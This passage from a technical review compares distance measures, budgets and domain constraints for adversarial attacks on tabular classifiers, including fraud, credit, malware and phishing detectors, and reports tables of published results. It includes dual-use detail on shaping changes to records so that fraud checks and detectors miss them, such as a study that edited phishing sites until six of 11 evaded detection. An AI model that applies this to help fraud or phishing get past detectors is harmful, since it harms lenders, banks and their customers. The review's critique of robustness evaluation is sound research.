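| DeepFool | 159.5 | 51.3 | 49 | 32.7 |
| LowProFool | 199 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 41.7 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack had the smallest average L2 distance of the five attacks on this model, at 0.19. It still raised this patient's body mass index by 13, which is about 38 kilograms for someone 1.70 metres tall. A nurse with the patient's previous record would notice the change immediately. A reader without that record would see a severely obese 24-year-old whose glucose is still in the range the study lists as normal, which is unusual but possible.

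The study describes LowProFool's body mass index value of 67.1 as unrealistic. The attack gave a second patient the same body mass index and the same glucose value of 199, which suggests that it stopped at the highest values in the data. If so, real patients had those measurements, though perhaps not together.

The label is a bigger problem. A glucose reading of 200 indicates diabetes in the study's own reference table, and the attack stopped at 199. A doctor might well agree with the model that someone with these measurements probably has diabetes, but the study counts the prediction as an error because the original patient did not have the disease.

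### Does success require a larger change?

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* concludes that there is a trade-off between an attack's success and its imperceptibility. The table gives the paper's results for its neural network on two of the datasets. The distances and feature counts are averages over all altered records, including those from failed attempts.

| Data and attack | Success | L2 | L-infinity | Features changed |
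|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sign step | 84.7% | 0.57 | 0.30 | 3.7 of 12 |
| Adult, iterative sign step | 85.2% | 0.57 | 0.30 | 3.7 of 12 |
| Adult, Carlini–Wagner | 45.2% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 3.1 of 12 |
| Adult, DeepFool | 84.5% | 0.96 | 0.42 | 4.7 of 12 |
| Diabetes, sign step | 72.7% | 0.79 | 0.30 | 7.5 of 8 |
| Diabetes, iterative sign step | 72.7% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 7.6 of 8 |
| Diabetes, Carlini–Wagner | 71.9% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 8.0 of 8 |
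| Diabetes, DeepFool | 72.7% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 7.5 of 8 |
| Diabetes, LowProFool | 72.7% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 7.6 of 8 |

The Adult results partly fit a trade-off between change size and success rate, since the attack with the smallest changes succeeded least often. But DeepFool made much larger L2 changes than the sign step without succeeding more often. On the diabetes data, Carlini–Wagner matched the sign step's success rate with about a quarter of its L2 distance. The sign step is designed to use its whole budget of 0.3, even if 0.1 would be enough.

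The study's other evidence is that successful attacks had larger distances than unsuccessful ones. This comparison may be misleading because the study counts an attack as successful if the model's answer is wrong afterwards, even if it was already wrong before. Against a linear support vector machine on the Adult data, Carlini–Wagner had a success rate of 14.8% with an average L2 distance of 0.0006. The model's error rate without any attack was 14.7%, so the attack added almost no errors. The study excluded this combination from its comparison because the success rate was below 30%.

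For the other four attacks, every success rate is within three percentage points of the accuracy of the model under attack. This would happen if the attacks reversed nearly all of the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Most attacks counted as unsuccessful would then be on records the model originally got wrong. Models tend to be unsure about such records, so a small change is often enough to reverse the answer. The difference in distance could therefore reflect which answers were easy to reverse. This comparison is weak evidence for a trade-off, though one may well exist.

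*TabAttackBench*, a larger comparison by some of the same researchers, tests five attacks on four models and 11 datasets, three of them with mixed features. It uses seven L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 1 and includes random noise as a baseline. Two of the models are transformers, the type of neural network used in modern language models. Attacks on these two needed larger budgets to succeed as often as they did on the simpler models, especially on the Adult data. On a dataset of electricity prices, all the attacks had high success rates, and Carlini–Wagner reached nearly 100% on three of the four models. The amount of change an attack needs evidently depends on the data and the model as well as on the attack.

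*TabAttackBench* measures imperceptibility with the four properties that have formulas and adds an outlier rate, the share of altered records that fall beyond a statistical cut-off. The outlier rate is closer to the second question, but it is still a calculation. An analyst may see nothing unusual in a statistical outlier, and a record with two contradictory fields may fall inside the cut-off. *TabAttackBench* also asserts that people can easily spot any change to a table. This is true when they can compare the altered record with the original, but it is untested when they see only the altered record.

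### Fields that fraud operators check

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* builds an assumption about the analyst into the norm itself. It multiplies the change to each feature by a weight before calculating the usual norm:

- α + βv if operators check the feature
- β(1 − v) if they don't

Here v is the feature's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With both at 0.5, the weights would be as follows.

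| Feature | v | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and important to the model | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Checked but unimportant | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Not checked and unimportant | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Not checked but important | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Changing an important feature counts 19 times as much when operators check it as when they ignore it. The attack therefore favors features that influence the model but that operators ignore. Unimportant features that nobody checks still have a fairly high weight because changing them achieves little.

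In the main experiment, the researchers used 1,000 German loan applications and treated the rejected ones as frauds. A model based on decision trees correctly flagged 82 of these in the test data, and the researchers then used three attacks to try to get them accepted. They assumed that investigators would mainly check ten of the 20 fields, including the loan's purpose and amount, but did not ask any investigators.

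| Attack | Checked fields changed, standard norm | Checked fields changed, new norm | Reduction | Average per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 64% | 7.2 to 2.6 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 16% | 6.8 to 5.7 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 16% | 1.9 to 1.6 |

The reductions compare each attack with the same attack using a standard norm. Every attack succeeded every time under both norms, so avoiding checked fields did not lower the success rate. However, the choice of attack mattered more than the choice of norm, since ZOO changed fewer checked fields with the standard norm than Boundary did with the new one. This is probably because ZOO adjusts features selectively, while Boundary starts with a large change and gradually reduces it.

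A further run also prevented the attacks from changing four fields that an applicant can't control, such as age, and the counts were 228, 418 and 153. Conference slides for *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* show these counts next to reductions of 64%, 16% and 16%, but those percentages come from the earlier run.

Some of the original attacks would have been easy to spot because they produced unrealistic values, such as a yes/no field with a value other than 0 or 1. Before the researchers corrected invalid entries, 87% of the values that HopSkipJump generated were unrealistic, compared with 48% for Boundary and 2% for ZOO.

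One successful attack changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the model's risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* calls such examples highly imperceptible. Changing only one field does leave less for an investigator to find, but if the applicant banks with the lender, the investigator can look up the account and detect the attack from that one false entry.

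The researchers also submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a real fraud detection system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original and accepted six automatically. Those six show that the attack can work outside the laboratory, but not whether people would notice the changes, because automatic acceptance bypassed the human check. The study doesn't report how human reviewers judged any of the other 38.

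### Missing experiments with analysts

None of these three studies of tabular data asked analysts to read the altered records, so their figures can't show how often an analyst would notice a change.

A simple experiment could test the second question. Researchers could show analysts genuine and altered records, one at a time, and ask which they would investigate. The genuine records are essential because analysts are suspicious of some of those too. If analysts flagged 20% of altered records and 19% of genuine ones, the changes would have added little suspicion. If they flagged only 5% of genuine records, the changes would be fairly noticeable, even though most altered records were not flagged.

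Such an experiment could also test the norms by comparing changes with the same L2 size but different forms, such as one flipped flag in some records and small changes to many numbers in others. If analysts flagged one form much more often than the other, L2 would be a poor measure of what they notice. The analysts would need to work at their normal speed and with their usual tools, since if they can look up a customer's previous payments, they may catch a change they would miss from the record alone.

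## Can a better distance be built for mixed records?

Researchers have proposed several replacements for a single L2 budget on mixed records. Some set separate budgets for binary flips and numeric changes, and others account for which features usually change together. Each proposal fixes a real fault but depends on a choice that the data don't determine, such as how many flips to allow, which features matter most or which model of the data to trust.

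### Separate budgets for numbers and categories

The simplest remedy is to stop adding numbers and flips together. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data*, present an attack called M-Attack that looks for the most damaging change within three limits:

- the L1 size of the changes to numbers is at most ε₁
- the number of changed categorical features is at most ε₂
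- a distance that allows for correlations between features is at most ε₃.

The second limit counts features rather than columns, so changing the merchant type counts as one change whether the analyst stores it in one column or ten.

Suppose ε₁ is 0.8 and ε₂ is 1, leaving the third limit aside. In the payment record, the attacker can move all 16 numbers by 0.05, flip one flag, or do both. An L2 budget of 1 would allow either change alone but not both, because their combined L2 size is 1.02. Separate budgets remove the need for an exchange rate between the two kinds of change, but they also prevent the attacker from giving up some of one to make more of the other. They suit an attacker whose two kinds of change draw on different resources, but not a fraudster who uses the same resources for both.

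Xu and colleagues chose L1 for the numbers because they wanted the attack to change few of them, whereas under the three-part convention they would have used L-infinity. With ε₁ at 0.8, the attacker can move a single number by 80% of its range. Having two budgets also makes models harder to compare. One model may be more robust when the attacker can flip two flags and change the numbers only slightly, and another when the attacker can change only the numbers.

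M-Attack keeps a probability for every category of every categorical feature so that it can use gradients to search over categories. At each step it draws a record from these probabilities, measures the model's error, and adjusts the probabilities and the numerical values together. Instead of using the strict count, it penalizes moving the probabilities away from the original categories.

Xu and colleagues compared M-Attack with attacks that change the numbers first and the categories afterwards, using records of online transactions, loan applications and advertising clicks. An attack counted as successful only if the altered record also passed a statistical filter, which rejected anything less likely than the bottom 10% of genuine records. M-Attack succeeded more often on the transactions and the clicks, while every method did well on the loans. This is evidence for searching both kinds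 of feature at once. We can learn little from it about whether the budgets were small, because the filter checked the altered records instead of human readers.

### Gower distance

An analyst who prefers a single number can use Gower distance, named after the statistician John Gower. It is the average, over all features, of these differences:

- for a number, |change| / range
- for a flag or category, 0 if the value is the same and 1 if it differs.

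The payment record has 25 features, so moving all 16 numbers by 0.05 gives a distance of 16 × 0.05 / 25 = 0.032, and flipping one flag gives 1/25 = 0.04. Moving one number by half its range gives 0.02, and flipping three flags gives 0.12. Each distance is the L1 size divided by 25, so the ranking is the same as under L1. A flip still adds as much distance as moving a number across its full range.

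Gower distance fixes the double counting of one-hot columns, since a changed category contributes 1 instead of 2. Like min-max scaling, it remains sensitive to outliers. One extreme payment makes every other change in the amount count for less, while a flip still contributes 0.04. The distance also depends on the number of features. If the analyst adds 25 columns that the attacker never changes, a budget of 0.04 allows two flips instead of one. Weights can correct for this, but the analyst has to choose them.

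Tools that explain a model's decisions also need a distance for mixed records. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, describe one that works on decision trees, or on other models that a tree can imitate closely. Among other things, it looks for a contrastive example, which is a record similar to the original that receives a different answer. A general way to find one is to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

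where x′ is the new record, y′ is the answer it should receive, λ sets how strictly, and d is a distance. One candidate for d is the L1 distance between scaled numbers plus the count of mismatched categories. This is Gower distance without the division by the number of features. It can be expressed through linear constraints, which is convenient for a tool like REASONX that relies on mixed-integer linear programming.

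Explanations and attacks use the distance for different purposes, however. A rejected applicant wants to know what real change would earn a loan, so the model's new answer should be correct, whereas an attacker wants the model's answer for the altered record to be wrong. A distance can therefore produce useful explanations without indicating whether the correct label has changed.

### Weighting features by importance

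A weighted norm multiplies each entry of δ by a weight before calculating its size:

‖v ⊙ δ‖₂ = √((v₁δ₁)² + … + (vₙδₙ)²).

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* gives high weights to features an expert would consider relevant. A loan officer presumably pays more attention to an applicant's salary than to their number of pets, so the weights should steer the attack toward changing the number of pets. The paper uses the absolute correlation between each feature and the label, chosen for its simplicity, instead of asking experts.

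If a distance weights each feature by its correlation with repayment (0.4 for salary and 0.02 for number of pets), moving the number of pets across its entire range adds only as much distance as moving salary by 5% of its range. But an applicant with the largest number of pets in the dataset would probably attract attention.

The paper's attack, LowProFool, minimises the weighted norm. The next table compares it with DeepFool, which minimises ordinary L2, on four credit datasets.

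| Data | Success, LowProFool | Success, DeepFool | L2, LowProFool | L2, DeepFool | Weighted L2, LowProFool | Weighted L2, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 0.344 | 0.210 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

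Each attack does better on the measure it minimises. The results show that an attacker can put most of a change on weakly correlated features and still succeed fairly often, but not that an expert would find the LowProFool records harder to spot. That depends on whether the weights match what experts look at.

There are good reasons to doubt that they do. Correlation measures only linear relationships, so if both the youngest and the oldest borrowers tend to default, age may have a correlation near zero even though a loan officer would watch it closely. Experts may also check a field, such as an employer's name, because it is easy to verify rather than because it predicts repayment. The fraud-operator norm at least starts from a stated list of checked fields.

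The correlations also come from the same kind of data the model was trained on. The experiment in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* measures the gap between a neural network and a simple linear statistic, but the paper attributes its successful attacks to the gap between what the model has learned and what an expert considers important.

The paper more usefully compares each change with the distance from the original record to its nearest neighbour in the data. The average weighted change was about 6% of that distance on the Default Credit Card data, and nearly four times as large on the Australian data. This ratio is easier to interpret than ε alone because it relates the change to the differences between real customers.

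### Features that move together

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, propose a more general constraint. They multiply δ by a matrix Ω before applying the norm:

‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

If Ω is diagonal, the distance is a weighted norm, and a change to feature i alone can be at most ε/Ωᵢᵢ. If Ω has off-diagonal entries, how much a change to one feature adds to the distance depends on how the other features change. The Mahalanobis distance uses L2 with Ω chosen so that ΩᵀΩ is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix.

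Take two standardised features with correlation ρ, and let a and b be the changes to them. Then

(Mahalanobis distance)² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

In the German Credit data, loan amount and duration have a correlation of 0.62, since people usually take longer to repay larger loans. The table shows three changes, measured in standard deviations.

| Change in amount | Change in duration | L2 | Mahalanobis |
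|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| +0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 | 1.15 |

Under L2, changing only the amount is the smallest change, and the two changes that alter both features are equally large. Under Mahalanobis distance, raising both amount and duration is the smallest change because larger loans usually run longer, and making a loan larger but shorter measures twice as large. L-infinity can't make this distinction. A drawback of Mahalanobis distance is that an attacker can reduce the measured size of a change by altering an additional field, which gives an analyst one more field to check.

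Erdemir and colleagues designed their constraint for defence. They trained neural networks on records altered within this constraint and compared them with networks trained on records with ordinary L2 changes of about the same average size. In the table, the covariance matrix comes from the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files. The percentages are the shares of attacks each network withstood, and the last column covers every training size they tested.

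| Task | Average L2 size in training | No adversarial training | L2 | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis minus L2, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% | +5.5 points |
| Windows malware | 6.7 | 73.0% | 86.3% | 89.0% | +0.5 to +2.7 points |
| Loan applications | 0.5 | 60.0% | 68.0% | 69.8% | +0.4 to +2.6 points |
| Twitter spam | 1 | 17.5% | 87.3% | 92.5% | −0.5 to +9.6 points |

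The gains are consistent but often small. The loan test used 155 altered applications, so a gain of 1.8 percentage points is about three applications. The loan networks were also poor classifiers. Their accuracy after training was around 66%, while approving every applicant in the dataset would be right 70% of the time. For spam, the paper claims an advantage for the Mahalanobis network at every training size, but at a size of 0.7 it withstood 89.1% of attacks, slightly fewer than the L2 network's 89.6%.

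On Windows malware, a much simpler constraint worked better than Mahalanobis distance at most of the perturbation sizes tested. Erdemir and colleagues restricted the training attacks to the three groups of features that adding bytes to a file can change. At size 25, the resulting network withstood 95.8% of attacks, against 89.0% with Mahalanobis distance. They call this a best case, since they chose the three groups knowing which attacks they would test. Even so, it suggests that knowing what an attacker can change may help more than a sophisticated distance.

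Part of the Mahalanobis advantage may come from how the comparison matched sizes. The two kinds of training change had roughly the same average L2 size, but individual Mahalanobis changes could be larger. In a further spam experiment, the researchers also capped the L2 size of every Mahalanobis change. With a training size of 0.3 and an attack budget of 0.5, the model withstood 30.5% of attacks after L2 training, 61.8% after Mahalanobis training and 47.9% after Mahalanobis training with the cap. The cap therefore removed almost half of the advantage.

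### The same statistic, used in opposite ways

For their diagonal version, Erdemir and colleagues also use the correlation between each feature and the label, but they let strongly correlated features change more, while LowProFool lets them change less. In the example of salary and pets, LowProFool would let the pets move 20 times as far as the salary. Under Erdemir and colleagues' version, the ratio would be reversed.

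Both choices make sense for their purposes. LowProFool is designed to avoid an expert's attention, whereas a defender needs to prepare for changes to the features that most affect the answer. But the two choices can't both define a small change, so anyone who reports a weighted budget needs to say whether the weights describe what people notice or what attackers are likely to exploit.

The choice of Ω also affects how robust a given model appears. Erdemir and colleagues took a spam detector trained on L2 changes and tried to prove, for each of 1,000 spam accounts, that no change within ε = 0.3 could fool the detector. They succeeded for 34.7% of the accounts when they measured changes by L2 distance, and for 80.2% when they used Mahalanobis distance.

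They present the second result as a better certificate, but it covers a different set of changes. In the two-feature example, the area within a given Mahalanobis distance is √(1 − 0.62²), or 78%, of the area within the same L2 distance. With many correlated features, the difference can be far greater.

### Mahalanobis distance with categories

The loan and spam experiments don't show how to handle mixed records, because they treated every feature as continuous and the loan experiment dropped categories without a natural order. Xu and colleagues try to handle mixed records with a version they call Mix-Mahalanobis distance, which M-Attack uses for its third limit. They calculate the covariance matrix over the numerical features and the one-hot columns together.

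This makes the cost of a category change depend on how common the categories are. If a category is unrelated to the other features, replacing option j with option k has a squared distance of

1/pⱼ + 1/pₖ,

where pⱼ and pₖ are the shares of records with each option. Suppose 50% of payments go to grocers, 49% to travel firms and 1% to jewellers. Changing a grocery payment to a travel payment has a distance of about 2, while changing it to a jewellery payment has a distance of about 10. Under L2, both have a size of 1.41. Charging more for a move to a rare category seems sensible, but the formula charges just as much for a move away from one.

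Xu and colleagues motivate the distance with the example of an 18-year-old loan applicant whose family status changes from "child" to "parent". There are few 18-year-old parents in the data, so the altered record looks odd. But the distance depends only on δ, which is the same if a 40-year-old's status changes in this way. The distance can therefore penalise changing status without changing age, but the penalty is the same at 18, where the result is strange, as at 40, where it is ordinary.

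Another problem is that the covariance matrix has no inverse, because one-hot columns always add up to 1. Xu and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the directions in which genuine records vary most. A change in any discarded direction then adds nothing to the distance. In the loan example, amount and duration mostly rise or fall together. If the analyst keeps only that direction, the distance for a larger but shorter loan drops from 1.15 to zero. Since real records hardly vary in the discarded directions, a change that breaks a strict relationship between features may not increase the distance at all.

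In their experiments, the penalty nevertheless kept most altered records about as likely as genuine ones, according to an estimate of the data's density. Without the penalty, the altered records were much less likely.

### Distance in a learned representation

Covariance describes only linear relationships. A neural network can learn more complicated ones, and *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* uses one to define its distance. The network is a variational autoencoder, which translates each record into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and then reconstructs the record from the code. The codes in this paper have 8 or 16 numbers. The attack has four steps:

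1. Translate the original record into its code z.
2. Add a change δ to the code.
3. Turn z + δ back into a record and give it to the classifier.
4. Adjust δ to make the classifier err while keeping ‖δ‖₂ small, and repeat.

The autoencoder's code depends on both numbers and categories, so changing a category no longer adds a fixed distance. If the autoencoder has learned the data well, a small step in the code should also lead to another realistic record.

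The paper introduces a measure called the in-distribution success rate:

success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

An altered record counts as an outlier if its code has a large Mahalanobis distance from the average code of the training data. The table compares the attack with the iterative sign step when both are used against an ordinary neural network.

| Data | Success, sign step | Outliers, sign step | In-distribution success, sign step | Success, latent attack | Outliers, latent attack | In-distribution success, latent attack |
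|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German Credit | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity | 62.6% | 0% | 62.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| Pendigits | 85.4% | 0.5% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| Covertype | 95.0% | 100% | 0% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |

The latent attack has the higher in-distribution success rate on five of the six datasets, though the margin on Pendigits is negligible. The comparison favours the latent attack in two ways. The sign step had a large L-infinity budget of 0.5, and a smaller one would probably have produced fewer outliers. The autoencoder that guides the latent attack also classifies records as outliers, and the resulting advantage might disappear with a different outlier detector.

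The outlier test may be too lenient because its printed formula compares the Mahalanobis distance with a cut-off intended for the squared distance. For a code of 16 numbers, that cut-off is 26.3, while the correct one for the unsquared distance is 5.1. If the software follows the printed formula, the true outlier rates for both attacks are higher than reported.

The German Credit results show how much a latent distance depends on the autoencoder. Trained on only 1,000 records, the autoencoder reconstructed 74% of the categorical values correctly. The dataset has 11 categorical features, so encoding and decoding a record would change about three of them on average, even with δ at zero. A latent distance of zero can therefore correspond to a visibly different record. On the Adult data, where the accuracy was 98.6%, the same process would change one categorical value in about every nine records.

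A small latent distance doesn't guarantee that few features change. On the Adult data, the attack changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 features. Adding a penalty on the L1 size of the change to the record barely reduced this number. The strongest penalty lowered the average to 4.6 and cut the attack's success rate from 51% to 29%.

A budget in latent space is also hard to interpret. A lender can discuss whether 500 euros is a small change, but not whether 0.5 is a small change to a latent code. Retraining the autoencoder or lengthening its code would change the distances between the same records, so researchers who report such a budget would need to publish the autoencoder with it.

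### Caps on the total and on each feature

Combining two ordinary norms avoids this dependence on a fitted model. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limit both the total change and the change to each feature:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B  and  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c.

In tests of three L1 attacks on image classifiers, the cap c was gradually lowered while B stayed fixed. In each of 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the cap could be lowered to 32/255 or less while preserving at least 95% of the original success rate. In one case, a cap of 4/255 reduced success only from 89% to 85%. The attacks compensated by spreading the change over more pixels.

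This held less reliably for models that had been adversarially trained. For two of these, one of the attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested, so no single cap suits all models.

The attacks also worked better when they stayed within the cap throughout the search. With a cap of 16/255 on small photographs, two attacks succeeded about 92% of the time this way, but only 47% and 4% of the time when the researchers trimmed the finished changes to fit. For the same reason, researchers who attack tabular data may underestimate the danger if they round or repair records only at the end.

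Shirian and colleagues tested only images, and a joint cap would probably be less useful on tables. A small photograph has 3,072 colour values, and an attack has to change at least 64 of them (about 2%) to use a total budget of 4 with a cap of 16/255 on each value. The payment record has only 16 numbers, so the same cap would limit their total change to about 1, and the budget of 4 would have no effect.

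Flags still need a separate rule, because an L-infinity cap can't limit the number of flips. For the payment record, an analyst could limit changes to the numbers to 0.8 in total and 0.1 each, and allow one flip. The attacker could then move all 16 numbers by 0.05 and flip one flag, but could not move any number by half its range.

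## What counts as a small change under the rules of the domain?

Every distance so far, including the separate caps on numeric changes and binary flips, measures how much an altered record differs from its original, but not whether the altered record could exist.

Suppose a bank summarises a customer's month as 10 payments with an average of 100 euros and a total of 1,000 euros. An attacker changes the average to 105 and the total to 950. Each number changes by only 5%, but the record is now impossible, because ten payments averaging 105 euros add up to 1,050. Raising the total to 1,050 instead would have kept the record valid. The two changes are the same size under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, because these norms don't depend on whether a number goes up or down. A distance that accounts for correlations would probably rank the valid change as smaller, but it wouldn't rule out the impossible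 one.

An ordinary event can also produce a large change under these norms. When a customer buys a phone and starts paying through the bank's app instead of its website, three flags may flip, with "new device" and "app" becoming 1 and "website" becoming 0, for an L1 size of 3 and an L2 size of 1.73. If averages range up to 10,000 euros and totals up to 100,000, the contradictory summary has an L2 size of only 0.0007 after min-max scaling. An L2 budget of 1 would therefore exclude the customer's change but still allow the contradictory summary, which is impossible in real data.

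### Rules for a valid record

A domain constraint is a rule that every valid record obeys. Simonetto and colleagues use four types of rule in their constrained adaptive attack. Here is how each type might apply to the payment data.

| Type of rule | Example | A change it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The number of payments is a whole number | 10 becomes 10.4 |
| Boundary | The share of foreign payments lies between 0 and 1 | 0.98 becomes 1.03 |
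| Immutability | The attacker can't change the date the account opened | 2019 becomes 2009 |
| Relationship | Total = number × average | The total becomes 950 when the average becomes 105 |

An altered record is feasible if it obeys all the rules. The attack keeps its L2 budget as well, so it accepts a change δ only if

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε  and  x + δ obeys every rule.

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) argue that records that break the rules pose no risk, because any system that checks its inputs can discard them. For example, only TCP network connections can have TCP flags, so a record that combines these flags with the UDP protocol is obviously fake. This reasoning holds only if someone has programmed the system to check. A lender that feeds its web form straight into a model might accept a contradictory application.

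### The effect of type rules

Even the simplest rules can change the result of a test. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a decision-tree model that classifies network traffic from two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state. They ran Boundary and HopSkipJump, which also appeared in the fraud-operator study, on 1,000 records. In one version, they rounded whole-number features and kept exactly one 1 in each set of one-hot columns. The table shows how often each attack changed the model's prediction.

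| Attack | Without type rules | With type rules |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |

Without the rules, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1, so its success rate of 81.8% is a poor guide to real traffic. The 42.9% rate with the rules may be too low, because the researchers applied them only after each attack had finished, which can undo a successful change. A2PM, which they set up for these feature types from the start, changed 89.2% of predictions.

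Silva and colleagues also calculate a robustness score from 0 to 100 that discounts invalid and distant records. The model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case against the attacks without rules, but 65 and 13 against the attacks with rules. Testing with impossible records therefore made the model look safer than it was. Much of the worst-case gap comes from A2PM, which the researchers included only among the attacks with rules. Without it, the worst-case score against those attacks would have been about 55 by their formula.

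The discount itself depends on distance and begins only when a record is further from the original than a set threshold. This threshold is 2 for each categorical feature plus the medians of the numerical features, or about 4 in this experiment. An attack can therefore change both the protocol and the connection state without penalty, and no rule checks whether the new protocol and state ever occur together.

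### Rules learned from data

Relations between features are harder to list than their types. Sheatsley and colleagues learn these relations with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant, which starts with a long list of possible rules and deletes any that a genuine record violates.

Suppose the data contains four kinds of connection: remote login over TCP, address lookup over TCP, address lookup over UDP, and clock setting over UDP. The algorithm deletes every prohibition that these records contradict, leaving two rules that forbid remote login over UDP and clock setting over TCP.

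Sheatsley and colleagues used the most permissive version of the algorithm in their experiments, to restrict attackers as little as possible. In this version, each possible rule specifies a single value for every feature, as in "the protocol is TCP or the service is address lookup". This version would learn no rules from the four connections above, because each possible rule fails for at least one of them.

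The permissive version still learned 5,330 rules from network records with 11 features and 1,995 from phishing records with ten. Up to 82% of the records altered by the iterative sign step broke at least one rule. A solver tried to repair these records by changing up to a fifth of their features. On the phishing data, it failed to repair about 40% of them, and some of the repaired records no longer fooled the model. Enforcing the rules raised the model's accuracy by up to 34%, and the researchers conclude that constraints make a model more robust.

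That conclusion depends on how well the attack satisfies the rules, because the study counted every record that still broke a rule as correctly classified. *CaFA* repeated the test on the phishing data with rules from the same algorithm. Its attack both satisfied the rules and fooled the model on 87.6% of records, compared with the 60% that Sheatsley and colleagues reported. Much of the apparent protection probably came from the weakness of the earlier attacks.

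*CaFA* uses rules from database research called denial constraints. A denial constraint lists conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records, such as having the same postcode but different cities. To test an altered record, the software compares it with selected training records. If one of these has a certain postcode and lists Luxembourg as the city, an altered record with that postcode can't have a different city. *CaFA* keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the training data violates it, so that a few faulty entries don't rule out a useful constraint.

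Learned rules can fail by rejecting genuine records or by accepting impossible ones. *CaFA* measured both failures on a bank's marketing records. To measure the second, the researchers altered genuine records to break one of four known rules and counted how many of the altered records the learned rules rejected.

| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Deliberate violations caught |
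|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The chosen set of rules has the best balance, but it misses a quarter of the violations and rejects about 12% of the bank's real clients. It may therefore accept attacks that are impossible in practice and reject ones that are possible.

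Some of the four known rules are doubtful too. One of them is that every client with an administrative job has secondary education. The study reports that all the records satisfy this rule, but the records cover only the bank's past clients, and a new applicant with an administrative job could have a university degree.

### From features to working web pages

The attack in *CaFA* has three stages. It first changes the record within the L-infinity budget of 1/30. It then repeats the attack up to 30 times, each time freezing the feature that contributes least. The contribution of feature i is

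gᵢδᵢ / Rᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient, δᵢ the change and Rᵢ the feature's range. Finally, a solver alters as few further features as it can to satisfy the learned rules. Successful records differed from the originals in 15–30% of their features on average.

The researchers then tried to turn the altered records into real web pages. They collected 11 phishing sites that their detector had caught and edited each site's code and address by hand to match the features generated by the attack. Six of the 11 sites (about 55%) evaded the detector, and the pages looked the same as before. The small L-infinity budget also kept costs down, since a large change to the address might have required buying a new domain.

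Adding the learned rules made the pages no easier to build than limiting the number of changed features alone. The rules included the fact that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler relations between the proportions of different kinds of link. The test covered only 11 sites, too few to show how much learned rules help, but few tests check whether an altered record can be turned into something that works.

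### The argument for L0

Sheatsley and colleagues argue that L0 best represents what an attacker can do in domains other than images. They reason that features in these domains differ in type and meaning, so other norms have no meaningful interpretation. They also think it is more useful to know which features an attacker can manipulate than how far the attacker could move all of them.

Euros and flags are different types, which is a fair objection to adding them together. But L0 still compares features, because it counts every change as equal, whatever its size. The fact that an attacker can manipulate only some features is an argument for listing those features rather than for using L0. An L0 budget of 1 limits how many features change, but it lets the attacker alter a date of birth as easily as a delivery note.

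The practical evidence is somewhat better. Sheatsley and colleagues built an attack that changes one feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its altered records broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for the iterative sign step. That comparison overstates the one-feature attack's advantage, because the sign step moves every feature at each step and so makes a larger total change. The web page results in *CaFA* are stronger evidence, since limiting the number of changed features helped produce pages that worked.

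A relation between features can also make the smallest L0 change infeasible. An attacker who wants to raise the average payment in the monthly summary must also change the total or the number of payments, so the smallest valid change has an L0 size of 2.

### An L2 budget combined with rules

The constrained adaptive attack starts with a gradient-based search that penalises broken rules. For the monthly summary, the penalty could be

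|total − number × average|.

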